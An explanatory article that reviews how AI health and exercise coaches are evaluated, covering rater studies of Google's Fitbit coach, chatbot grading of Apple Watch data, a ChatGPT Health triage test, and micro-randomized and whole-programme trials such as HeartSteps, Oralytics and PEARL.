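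These figures are hard to reconcile, since raters with guidelines alone had agreement scores of 0.75 in one experiment and 0.22 in the other. The second experiment was also small, as its statistics imply 15 agreement scores across the three groups. Training clearly improves agreement, but this is expected because practice with feedback teaches raters to apply Google's standard. The raters without guidelines, who probably resemble ordinary users most, hardly agreed at all.

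The published agreement figures come from the general raters, who did not judge safety. The clinicians settled their differences by live discussion, and Winslow and colleagues give no agreement score for their harm ratings. They also do not publish the scores the coach received, so readers cannot tell what share of its answers was wrong or harmful.

Google also uses automated raters, prompting a Gemini model to grade the coach's answers. The coach runs on Gemini too, so both could have the same blind spots. The team leaves the more subjective and high-risk judgments to people.

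By October 2025, Patel and Thng had reported more than a million human annotations and more than 100,000 hours of human evaluation under SHARP, or about six minutes per annotation. That is a serious effort, but the totals don't show how often the coach gives wrong answers.

Even if the clinicians had found no harmful answers to any of the 415 Ask Coach questions, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1 in 140, at 95% confidence. At that rate, half a million users asking one question each would receive about 3,600 harmful answers.

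Users found problems that the raters had missed. Google released Insights explorer to volunteers for five months from October 2024, and 13,300 people used it. In surveys, diaries and interviews, they said they liked seeing trends and links, such as those between activity and sleep. They complained that answers were generic or told them things the app already showed, and many "did not know what to ask". Google added memory to Ask Coach partly because of these complaints. The volunteers were keen early adopters, and they reported satisfaction, which doesn't show that their health improved.

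### Plans judged blind

In November 2026 another Google team, Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), published the scores as well as the method. They asked whether a language-model coach writes better plans if it is first given a forecast of how different habits would change the user's body.

The forecasts come from a model called SensorWM, trained on 2.28 million person-weeks of wearable data from about 97,000 people. Starting from someone's recent readings, it projects the next 12 weeks under different combinations of steps, sleep and cardio exercise. These alternative futures are the "counterfactual" trajectories. The software converts each one into a Coachable Health Age, which is the person's real age plus

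$$\Delta\text{Age}=\frac{1}{0.1}\sum_i w_i\ln(\text{HR}_i)$$

Here $\text{HR}_i$ is the hazard ratio for one habit or reading, meaning the disease risk associated with it in published studies, relative to a reference level. The weight $w_i$ prevents double counting, because people who walk a lot also tend to do more cardio. The 0.1 reflects a rise of about 10% in the risk of death with each year of age.

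The team's hypothetical example is a 29-year-old with 9,000 steps a day, 420 minutes of raised heart rate a week, a resting pulse of 60 and seven hours of sleep. The steps, with a hazard ratio of 0.88 and a weight of 0.48, take 0.6 years off the person's age. The exercise takes off another 2.4 years, and pulse and sleep change nothing because they are at their reference levels, so the health age is 26. Adding the measure to age, sex and body mass index only slightly improved prediction of heart and metabolic disease, raising the C-index from 0.649 to 0.654 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

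The software ranks possible plans by the years they would take off and the effort they would demand, which it estimates from how far each plan departs from the person's habits. It screens the plans for safety and passes the best to the language model, which writes a 12-week plan. For comparison, the same model wrote plans from the same wearable history without forecasts.

Five certified lifestyle coaches and five board-certified clinicians each compared the two plans for 49 people without knowing which was which. The coaches preferred the forecast-based plan in 71.4% of 245 comparisons and expected people to stick to it better in 71.0%. The clinicians judged exercise intensity safe in 99.2% of ratings of the forecast-based plans and 97.6% of ratings of the others. The difference, two unsafe ratings against six, could easily be due to chance.

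All five lifestyle coaches tended to prefer the forecast-based plans, and a majority favoured them in 43 of the 49 cases. The biggest difference was in contrasting the benefits of change with carrying on as before, which the coaches credited 73.5% of forecast-based plans with doing, but only 5.7% of the others. That difference is less impressive because the other plans had no forecast to draw on. A projected younger age may also impress a reader whether or not it is correct, and clinicians thought some of the promised reductions, of four to five years in 12 weeks, were too optimistic.

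The ratings also exposed a gap in the filter, which capped sleep targets at nine hours but set no ceiling on steps. Some plans told people who were already very active and slept too little to walk even more. Reviewers caught this before any user received such a plan.

Lee and colleagues state that their projections reflect associations in observational data and may not be causal. For example, people recovering from flu start walking more as their resting pulse falls. A model trained on such weeks can overestimate how much walking lowers resting pulse, and will then predict too large a drop for a healthy person who adds 2,000 steps.

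Nobody followed any of these plans, because the team wrote them from old records. The coaches' judgment of adherence was therefore a prediction about people they didn't know. Ratings can find obvious mistakes, such as a claim that contradicts medical consensus, a dangerous workout or a shaming tone, before anyone gets hurt. They can't detect a wrong sensor reading if the raters take the data as given. For the SHARP safety question, raters are told to assume that the user acts on the advice, which is prudent when looking for danger but doesn't test whether users do. Only trials that follow people and measure their health can show benefit.

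### How rigorous the published evaluations are

*Evaluation Strategies for Large Language Model-Based Models in Exercise and Health Coaching* (2025), a scoping review, collected 20 studies published between March 2023 and July 2025. Human ratings appeared in 80% of them. The reviewers gave each study one point for each of the following:

- a test in a real or simulated user setting
- real user data
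- validated questionnaires
- a reported measure of agreement between raters
- a comparison with another model or a human expert

They report a median of 2.5 out of 5 and class 55% of the studies, those scoring 1 or 2, as low in rigour.

The review's two headline figures can't both be right, because if 11 of 20 studies score 2 or less, the median is 2. The review's table also gives two studies a total of 2 each when their points sum to 3. Correcting these totals makes the median 3 and the share of low-rigour studies 45%. The broad finding holds either way, because few of the studies meet more than three of the criteria.

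The score is also lenient because no point depends on whether users followed the advice or became healthier. One of the two studies with full marks tested a coach called GPTCoach with 16 people and three months of health data from their phones. This well-designed test of how the coach talks found that 93% of its behaviour was consistent with motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons to change.

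### A decade of Apple Watch data

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to let users connect wearable data and medical records. According to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), OpenAI said more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

The Washington Post's technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements from his Apple Watch and asked it to grade his heart health. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026) reprints his account. ChatGPT gave him an F, then raised the grade to a D after he connected his medical records. His own doctor disagreed, saying his risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research,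 called the analysis "baseless".

The column attributes much of the bad grade to how the software treated weak measurements. ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise, which independent researchers have found is 13% too low on average. It also emphasized heart rate variability, which wrist devices measure poorly. Fowler's resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch, and the software treated the jumps as changes in his body. Anthropic's Claude, given the same kind of data, graded him C and also relied too heavily on the VO2 max estimate. Neither chatbot suggested a blood test for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that his doctor later checked.

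One user's test can't establish an error rate, and no agreed standard defines a B in heart health. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) sets Fowler's account beside a favourable one from the same week, by a US health official whose daughter has a rare disease. Still, Fowler's test followed one person's flawed data through to the verdict and showed that verdict to his own doctor, which a rating panel may not do. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their products don't provide clinical assessments, although both products had given him a detailed one.

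### The Mount Sinai triage test

A coach also has to recognize when the user needs a doctor instead of coaching. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), at Mount Sinai in New York, tested this in ChatGPT Health within days of its launch and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, with and without measurements such as lab results and vital signs. They ran each version in 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and gender, added a remark that could bias the judgment, or mentioned an obstacle to getting care. For each of the resulting 960 answers, ChatGPT Health had to choose A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor within weeks, C for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct letters, with very high agreement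 (a kappa of 0.90).

The headline result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. That is 33 of 64 answers, all about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a peer reviewer questioned so small a base, the team added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. For conditions that needed only watching at home, it sent people to a doctor unnecessarily in 65% of answers.

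Reviewers also objected that patients don't write like this, and that real users don't ask for a single-letter answer. The team had not tried other wording, but argued that clean, complete cases probably made the test easier than real life.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording directly in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the Mount Sinai cases through six leading models, but not ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. The under-triage rate for the same two emergencies varied with the format.

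| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |

Every free-text "miss" recommended prompt care, typically being seen the same day and going to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the free-text answers, and they scored this advice as C. A physician who audited a sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and doubted that the asthma case required D. About 60% of the free-text answers made their advice conditional on something the patient could check or report, so a follow-up message might have settled the matter, but neither study allowed one.

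The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in an emergency. But the replication doesn't show that the product is safe. In the version with measurements, the asthma patient had low oxygen, poor airflow and raised carbon dioxide, which the Mount Sinai team reads as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health answered C to 13 of the 16 variations. When given the original wording and asked for a letter answer, the six other models chose D in all 12 attempts, although they saw only the basic version of the case. According to the study's log, ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which may explain the difference.

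Measurements sometimes made ChatGPT Health less safe, which matters for a product built to take in body data. Its overall accuracy was 78% with measurements and 55% without them. But the product under-triaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 answers with lab results and in none without them. In one scenario, a person had thoughts of suicide and had identified a method. The product displayed its crisis message in all 16 conversations without measurements and in none of the 16 with them.

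The model's stated confidence did not help identify errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared when the team compared answers about the same case.

### Whether the same data get the same answer

When Fowler repeated his question about his heart, ChatGPT gave grades ranging from F to B, and Claude gave grades from C to B-. OpenAI could not reproduce the variation, but said that ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. Anthropic attributed Claude's variation to the nature of chatbots, which usually pick each word partly at random. Fowler also found that ChatGPT lost track of his age and gender between conversations and sometimes left out blood tests it had access to.

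If a grade can move from F to B with no change in the data, a user who rises from D to C after three months of training cannot tell from the grade whether the training helped.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues measured repeatability more systematically with an asthma case of their own. They gave each model the same case 25 times and required it to answer with a letter. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times and something less urgent 21 times, so two people who sent it identical messages would have received different advice about 28% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was perfectly repeatable but, by the test's standard, wrong every time, because it never chose the emergency department. When the models could answer in their own words, both recommended emergency care in all 25 runs.

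The Mount Sinai test ran each variation only once, so it can't separate this kind of randomness from the effects it was meant to measure. Three of the 16 asthma patients with measurements received the right answer, and the difference between them and the other 13 could come from a detail of the prompt or from chance.

Designers can remove some of the variation by keeping calculations out of the language model. Lee and colleagues compute health age with a fixed formula, so the same readings always produce the same number. The language model only writes about the result. When they asked language models to estimate health age directly, the estimates varied with the settings. Those estimates also correlated weakly with an established heart-health score, at 0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the formula.

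A coach's maker could easily measure how much its answers vary by asking it the same question 25 times with one user's data held fixed, publishing the spread, and repeating the test after every update. The SHARP principles include no such test. Their agreement scores compare several raters' judgments of a single answer, so a coach could score well while giving a user different answers to the same question.

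## Trials that randomize each message

Raters can judge whether advice looks sensible, but only a trial can show whether it changes what people do. An ordinary randomized trial tests a whole app. Suppose researchers give a walking app to half of 200 volunteers, and six weeks later those with the app walk 500 more steps a day than those without it. Each app user has had perhaps a hundred messages, a wrist tracker, a weekly goal and the knowledge that someone is counting their steps. The 500 steps are the combined effect of all of these, so the designer still doesn't know whether the mid-afternoon message did anything, or whether it stopped working in week three.

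The app's logs can't show whether its messages work, because a well-designed app sends them when people are sitting still, so moments with a message already differ from moments without one. Testing every possible schedule in its own group is also impossible. With five chances a day to send a message for six weeks, there are 210 decisions about whether to send one, and the number of possible schedules has 64 digits.

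A micro-randomized trial avoids this problem by randomizing each person again at every decision point. For example, someone might be randomly assigned to get a walking suggestion at 3 p.m. on Monday and none at 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

### What happens at each decision point

In the first HeartSteps trial, 44 sedentary adults used the app for 42 days. Each participant chose five daily times, at least 90 minutes apart, when the app could send a suggestion. The trial followed the same steps at each of these times.

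1. Availability check. The app sent nothing to anyone who was driving, had just been exercising, had switched suggestions off or had no internet connection.
2. Randomization. With probability 0.4 the app sent nothing. With probability 0.3 it suggested a walk of two to five minutes, and with probability 0.3 it sent an "anti-sedentary" suggestion to get up and move for a minute or two.
3. Proximal outcome. A wristband counted steps over the next 30 minutes, whether or not a suggestion had gone out.
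4. Analysis. After the trial, researchers compared the available moments that got a suggestion with the available moments that didn't.

Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, reanalysed data from 37 participants, who were available at 6,137 of 7,629 decision points (80%). Each person contributed about 166 small experiments on average, which is how such a small trial can detect an effect. One person's afternoons resemble each other, so the moments aren't independent, and the analysis has to allow for that.

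### The quantity the trial estimates

For decision point $t$, let $A_t$ be 1 if the app sends a message and 0 if it doesn't, let $I_t$ be 1 if the person is available, and let $Y_t$ be the proximal outcome. The trial estimates

$$\beta_t=\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_t(\bar A_{t-1},1)-Y_t(\bar A_{t-1},0)\;\middle|\;I_t=1\,\right]$$

Here $\bar A_{t-1}$ is everything the app has sent this person so far, and $Y_t(\bar A_{t-1},1)$ is the outcome they would have, after that history, if a message went out now. $\beta_t$ is the average difference in proximal outcome between prompting and not prompting at a decision point, among people available then, given how the trial has treated them so far. Statisticians call it the causal excursion effect because it compares two brief departures from the trial's routine. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person at one moment, but randomization makes the prompted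 and unprompted groups alike on average, so the trial can compare them instead.

The effect in the formula depends on the treatment history. HeartSteps 1 sent each participant two to three suggestions a day, so its result is the effect of one more suggestion on someone who already gets that many. The same suggestion might have a larger effect in an app that sends only two a week.

As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 participants are available at three o'clock one afternoon. The app prompts 48 of them, who average 290 steps in the next half hour, and the other 32 average 250. The estimated effect is 40 steps, and the calculation excludes the 20 unavailable people.

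This subtraction fails when an algorithm varies the probabilities. In a second invented example, the algorithm prompts mostly at home, where people walk more anyway.

| Place | Probability of a prompt | Prompted moments, mean steps | Unprompted moments, mean steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.8 | 80 moments, 300 | 20 moments, 280 | 20 |
| Office | 0.2 | 20 moments, 140 | 80 moments, 100 | 40 |

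The true average effect is 30 steps, but subtracting the mean for all unprompted moments (136) from the mean for all prompted moments (268) gives 132. Weighting each moment by one over the probability of the choice the system made corrects this. A prompted moment at home then counts 1.25 times and a prompted moment at the office counts five times, and the weighted means are 220 and 190, a difference of 30. This only works if the system has saved the probability of every choice.

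### HeartSteps 1 and the fading effect

Averaged over the six weeks and both kinds of suggestion, a suggestion raised the step count in the next half hour by 14%, or 35 steps on top of an average of 253 (p = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Walking suggestions raised it by 24%, or 59 steps (p = 0.02), while anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect.

The effects behind those averages declined steeply during the study. At the start, a suggestion of either kind added 66%, or 167 steps, and a walking suggestion added 107%, or 271 steps. If the effect shrank in a straight line, it would have reached zero after about four weeks, based on the starting and average figures.

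Missing data don't seem to explain the result. About 9% of the half-hour step counts were missing, and *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) compared five analysis methods, including two designed for missing data. All five gave a positive effect that wore off.

Yu and Qian analysed the step counts minute by minute. People began to respond about 10 minutes after a notification, and the response tapered off at around 40 minutes, so the 30-minute outcome misses the end of some walks. Both kinds of suggestion worked in the first weeks, but only on weekdays. Suggestions also worked better for people who had taken fewer than 56 steps in the previous half hour. Unlike the original analysis, theirs found that anti-sedentary suggestions had an early effect, which was initially larger than that of walking suggestions but faded faster. The two results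 may be compatible, since a minute of stretching adds few steps to a half-hour total. But the analysis made many comparisons on only 37 people, and the weekend finding in particular needs to be replicated before anyone bases a rule on it.

It is less clear why the effect fades. Yu and Qian suspect that participants got used to the messages, and suggest more varied wording. The trial randomized messages but not how often people got them over the weeks, so almost everyone reached their fiftieth suggestion around the twentieth day. The data therefore can't show whether people tired of the messages or the novelty of the device wore off.

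Other trials of the same design have had mixed results on whether prompts work in the short term. The systematic review *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* includes four micro-randomized trials that found prompts raised steps within the next hour or so, and three that found no change.

### How a bandit updates its choice

An obvious response to fading is to send fewer messages and pick better moments. The later HeartSteps trials used a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to do this. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler has to play different machines to find out which pays best. Caro's *Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior* describes such algorithms as predicting the best action for a user from all the data so far, while still learning how the alternatives compare. "Contextual"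 means that the prediction depends on the situation, such as the hour or the person's recent activity. Unlike fuller kinds of reinforcement learning, a bandit learns from the immediate reward of each choice and doesn't plan ahead.

Oralytics, a phone app paired with a sensor toothbrush, uses a bandit to decide twice a day whether to send a prompt about brushing. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe an update every Sunday morning. Like the HeartSteps algorithm, this one holds a belief about how much a prompt helps in a given situation, with a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. New data suggest a gain of $d$ with variance $w$, and the belief becomes

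$$m'=\frac{m/v+d/w}{1/v+1/w},\qquad v'=\frac{1}{1/v+1/w}$$

so that whichever figure is less uncertain counts for more. Suppose, with invented numbers and a single situation, that the algorithm starts by expecting no gain, give or take 10 seconds of brushing. It therefore puts the chance that a prompt helps at 50%. The first week's data suggest a gain of 8 seconds, give or take 5. The new belief is 6.4 seconds, give or take 4.5, and the chance that a prompt helps is 92%. If the second week's data, equally precise, show no gain at all, the belief drops to 3.6 seconds and the chance to 86%.

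Like HeartSteps, Oralytics uses Thompson sampling, which sets the probability of sending a prompt according to the estimated chance that sending one is better than not. Oralytics first passes that chance through a smooth curve so that repeat runs of the trial would settle on similar rules.

The real algorithm updates several weights at once, for the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person opened the app the day before. It learns one set of weights for everybody because Trella and colleagues judged that separate models would learn too slowly with only 140 decisions per person. However, a shared model can't fit an individual with unusual habits.

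### Why no probability reaches 0 or 1

If prompts work well for enough weeks, a bandit algorithm with no limit on its probabilities would prompt almost every time. Designers cap the probability of a prompt, partly to keep enough unprompted moments for comparison. If the probability is 0.99, each unprompted moment gets a weight of 100 under inverse-probability weighting, so one unusual afternoon can change the estimate substantially.

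The algorithm also needs this variety because a person who ignores prompts in January may welcome them in May, and software that has stopped sending them cannot detect the change. The software must therefore sometimes deliberately make the choice that currently looks worse. This matters little for a walking suggestion, but it would be harder to justify for a drug dose.

The probability of sending each message must also stay known when the system fails. During the Oralytics trial, the server that ran the algorithm went down in November 2023 and again in January 2024, affecting 23 and 24 participants respectively. Their phones followed schedules already stored for the rest of their 70 days. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it sent each message with a 50% probability.

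### Putting burden into the reward

A bandit that counts only the next half hour will overlook annoyance, because each message can be worth sending while all of them together drive the user away. Where HeartSteps sets a higher bar for prompting after heavy messaging, Oralytics changes the reward. In simplified form,

$$R_t=Q_t-C_t$$

where $Q_t$ is the quality of brushing, scored in seconds, and $C_t$ is a penalty for what a prompt is likely to cost in later responses. If a prompt adds 5 seconds tonight but carries a penalty of 8 for a heavily prompted person (invented figures again), the algorithm sees a loss of 3 and learns to keep quiet in that situation. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) uses the penalty only to steer the learning, and still judges competing algorithms by brushing itself. That is a sensible separation, because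 otherwise a designer could improve the score by shrinking the penalty.

Designers still set the size of the penalty by judgment, before they have seen many tired users. The JustWalk study used a blunter rule and counted people as receptive only if they had received fewer than six messages in the past 72 hours and had walked after notifications.

### Rehearsing on simulated users

Changing an algorithm halfway through a registered trial makes it hard for others to know what the trial tested, so teams try to settle the algorithm's design before the trial starts. They write a program that imitates users, run each candidate algorithm on it hundreds of times, and pick the one that does best.

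The simulation of users is the weak point. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) explains that the Oralytics team had data from 32 people who used an earlier toothbrush and app for 28 days. Nobody in that study received a message, so the data covered how people brush but not how they react to a prompt. The designers had to base the simulated reactions on expert opinion and assumptions.

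In simulations run before the trial, one shared model had done better than separate models for each person. After the trial, Trella and colleagues rebuilt the simulator from the trial's data and ran the comparison 500 times. The shared model again had the higher brushing score, 69.72 to 69.38, but the gap was only about a third of a second of brushing, so the choice of model hardly mattered.

Simulated users can quickly go out of date. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares the second and third HeartSteps trials, in Seattle, with the fourth, which began in Southern California in June 2020. The Seattle participants walked most between noon and 3 p.m. The Californians walked most in the early morning and late afternoon, perhaps because more of them worked from home. A simulator built only on the Seattle data would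 have tested the algorithm on a daily walking pattern that didn't match the Californians'.

Xu and colleagues therefore build their simulator in stages. They train a model on about 1,500 tracker wearers in *All of Us*, a US health study without prompts, refine it on earlier HeartSteps data, and then adjust it to what experts expect of the next group. The model has to generate each hour from past data alone, because otherwise tomorrow's prompt could affect today's simulated steps. When they replayed the HeartSteps series, it reproduced differences between people better than simpler simulators did. They have not yet shown that it leads designers to a better algorithm.

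### The later HeartSteps trials

According to Xu and colleagues, the second trial had 59 participants, the third had 60, and the fourth had 79 and followed each person for a year. Published accounts differ on who took part in the Seattle trials. Xu and colleagues describe cardiac patients followed for six and nine months, while *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025) describes people newly diagnosed with mild high blood pressure, followed for 90 and 270 days. Anyone applying the results to a particular patient would need to know which description is correct.

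*Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* analyzes the prompts to interrupt sitting, using data from 38 people in the second trial and 44 in the third, or roughly seven in ten of the participants Xu and colleagues count. Participants' availability complicates the evaluation because it depended partly on what the algorithm had already done, so two algorithms tested on the same people would face different sets of moments.

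*A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* models 10 participants from the year-long trial, picked because they had less than 40% of key data missing and enough variation within the day. This selection is reasonable for building a model, but people who keep answering surveys for a year are probably the ones who tire of prompts least. These later papers are mainly about algorithms and patterns of behaviour, and they don't overturn the first trial's finding that the effect fades.

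### Oralytics

The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Its 79 participants, recruited through dental clinics in Los Angeles, each took part for 70 days. The main question in its US trial registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, is whether a prompt improves the next brushing score. Trella and colleagues left that question to a separate analysis and examined whether the algorithm had learned anything.

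The researchers reran the trial 500 times in a simulator where prompts made no difference in a chosen situation, then compared what the algorithm learned there with what it had learned from real people. In one situation (evening, poor brushing of about 28 seconds, few recent prompts, app unopened the day before), it had come to favour prompting by more than chance would explain. In another (morning, nearly ideal brushing, many recent prompts, app opened), it had correctly come to favour prompting less. In a third, the learning curve looked just as convincing, but the simulated runs produced the same curve by chance. Anyone shown a rising curve as proof that a coach is learning about its user should ask for this check.

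Many prompts also came too late. Participants gave their usual brushing times before the trial, and the app used those times for all 70 days. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days that contained both a prompt and brushing, the person had brushed first. When the prompt came first, it was an average of 2.2 hours early. Late prompts pull the estimated effect of prompting towards zero, so a disappointing result could reflect bad timing as much as bad messages.

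The share is somewhat uncertain because the two papers give different times for the prompts. Gullapalli and colleagues report that prompts went out at the stated brushing time, and Trella and colleagues report that they went out an hour before it. If Trella and colleagues are right and the analysis assumed prompts went out at the stated time, fewer than 47.6% of prompts were late.

The repair is to predict the brushing time from the person's recent habits and send the prompt at

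$$I_t=\hat\mu_t-\alpha\hat\sigma_t$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ is the predicted time, $\hat\sigma_t$ is the uncertainty of the prediction and $\alpha$ sets how cautious to be. With $\alpha$ at 1 and a predicted time of eight o'clock, someone whose brushing time is uncertain by 20 minutes gets a prompt at 7:40, and someone whose time is uncertain by two hours gets it at six. Gullapalli and colleagues measure success by how often brushing follows within a set number of hours. On the old data, the share within three hours rose from 43% to 52%.

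A follow-up randomized trial now uses this method. Among its first 20 people to finish, the share within three hours was 59%, compared with 49% for the times the participants had stated. The gains within one or two hours were not statistically significant. The comparison also slightly favours the new method, because prompts went out at the predicted times and may have shifted some brushing to the minutes after them. People with erratic routines gained little or nothing. These results concern the timing of prompts, not whether brushing improved.

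### YourMove's controller

A bandit algorithm learns which choice works best in each situation. YourMove, a walking programme from the University of California, San Diego, instead uses methods from control engineering, which is also applied in pacemakers and climate control. Its protocol, *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention* (2025), describes two phases.

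In the first phase, the software experiments on one person, using their responses to build a mathematical model of how that person's steps depend on goals, rewards, stress, busyness and weather. In the second phase, a controller uses the model to predict how the person will respond to possible step goals and reward points, and chooses the ones that should bring them closer to a target such as a steady 7,500 steps a day. It then compares the prediction with what happened and corrects itself. If the model predicts 7,000 steps for a goal of 7,200 and the person walks 6,200 (invented figures), the controller might keep the same goal and offer more points the next day.

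This approach lets designers forecast a person's behaviour over days, whereas a bandit only estimates the next half hour. But it also requires a model whose structure is roughly right, which YourMove takes from a psychological theory of behaviour, and enough data from each person to fit that model. Oralytics, by contrast, could use everyone else's brushing data to help a new participant from the first day.

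YourMove tests the approach in a 12-month randomized trial of 386 inactive adults aged 25 to 80. The comparison group gets the same smartwatch, weekly texts and up to $50 in rewards, but with a fixed step goal and fixed points. This comparison is much more demanding than no programme at all, but it won't isolate the controller's effect, because the YourMove group also gets a tool that helps people try out exercise strategies for a week at a time and judge the results. According to the protocol, results were expected by early 2026.

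### What randomizing messages can't show

Trials this small can't detect rare harm. The HeartSteps 1 analyses cover about 3,700 suggestions, but only 37 people received them. These trials also miss harm that builds up over time, because they compare moments with and without a prompt. If three weeks of extra walking makes a knee sore, it hurts after both kinds of moment, so the comparison doesn't show the harm.

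Trials that randomize each message can't show lasting benefit because every participant gets both conditions, often on the same day, so a long-term outcome such as blood pressure can't be attributed to either one. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) tries to address this for HeartSteps 1 by tracing a path from suggestions, through steps in the next half hour, to average daily steps in week six. However, only the suggestions were randomized. Keen participants may both walk after a prompt and walk more in week six, and separating their keenness from any effect of the earlier walking takes assumptions that randomization doesn't guarantee. Daily steps in the trial's last week are also only a proxy for a habit, and a weaker one for health.

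Adding up the effects of individual messages doesn't give the effect of the whole programme. At 35 extra steps each, the two or three daily suggestions in HeartSteps 1 come to about 85 steps a day, less than a minute's walking. The true figure could be lower if people skip a later walk to make up for the earlier one, or higher if the app's goals and displays get them moving at unprompted hours. Comparing moments with and without a message can't detect that last gain, because it is present in both. Comparing people with their own past doesn't solve the problem. In the year-long HeartSteps trial, Spruijt-Metz and colleagues planned a week with the tracker alone before everyone got the app, but a before-and-after difference from the summer of 2020 would include the effects of the pandemic as well as the coaching. To measure a whole programme, researchers have to randomize people instead of moments,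 as the DIAMANTE trial did and as Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025) did in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*.

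## Randomized trials of whole coaching programmes

One of the largest randomized trials of exercise prompts chosen by a learning algorithm is PEARL, which Google ran on 13,463 users of its Fitbit trackers in 2024. Unusually, it separates the effect of being prompted from the effect of choosing the prompts well. Google released a preprint in 2025, and Lee, Hegde and colleagues published the final version, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, on 17 November 2026.

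### PEARL's four groups

US adults aged 22 to 60 who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day joined the trial through an invitation in the Fitbit app. A computer randomly assigned each of them to one of four groups for 60 days.

- The control group got no study messages.
- The random group got one message a day, with its theme and time (6 a.m. or 3 p.m.) chosen at random.
- The survey group got one message a day, weighted towards whatever obstacles the person had reported in a questionnaire at the start. Someone who scored low on planning got more messages about planning.
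- The learned group got one message a day chosen by a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

All the messages came from the same library of about 155, sorted into six themes such as ability, planning and social opportunity. Everyone kept Fitbit's ordinary reminders to move, so the control group had an unmodified Fitbit, which is a harder comparison than no coaching.

The algorithm is a contextual bandit, like those in HeartSteps and Oralytics, with 12 options (six themes at two times of day). Early each morning it predicts, for each person and option, how far the person's step count over the next 24 hours will exceed their usual count before the study. On some days it sends the option with the highest prediction, and on others it picks one at random to keep learning. It retrains weekly on all participants' data. Sending no message is not an option, so the algorithm can't learn to hold off messaging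 a tired user.

The table shows how many more daily steps one group gained than another, compared with the month before the study.

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 | P value at month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vs no prompts | +296 | +210 | 0.01, unadjusted |
| Learned vs random | +218 | +147 | 0.19, adjusted |
| Learned vs survey | +238 | +135 | 0.20, adjusted |
| Random vs no prompts | +78 | +63 | 0.60, adjusted |
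| Survey vs random | −20 | +12 | 0.88, adjusted |

The 210 extra steps at month 2 are about 4% of the baseline of 5,618, or roughly two minutes of walking a day. The researchers had named four month-2 comparisons as primary, and they adjusted only those four P values for multiple comparisons. None of the four was statistically significant. The comparison between learned prompts and no prompts was significant, but it was not a primary comparison.

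A reader who sees only the published abstract could easily take the 210-step result for a prespecified primary finding, because the abstract introduces it with the words "prespecified primary analyses". The methods section leaves that comparison out of its list of those analyses. The journal accepted the manuscript by Lee and colleagues in August, and the abstract of that version did not mention the non-significant month-2 comparisons. The published abstract does, and the paper's conclusion states that the primary outcome was not significant. Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues posted a protocol, *Evaluating PEARL* (2024), on a public registry in the year of the trial, but the team registered the study with ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, only afterwards.

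### How much learning adds

Learning may have added something even though the result was not significant. The gap of 147 steps between learned and random prompts has a standard error of 83, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +309. If the true gap were 147 steps, a trial with this much noise would find it significant less than half the time. The month-1 gaps are clearer (P = 0.005 against random prompts and 0.002 against survey-based ones), but the team had classed month 1 as secondary. The most likely reading is that learning helped a little at first and lost about a third of its advantage by the second month.

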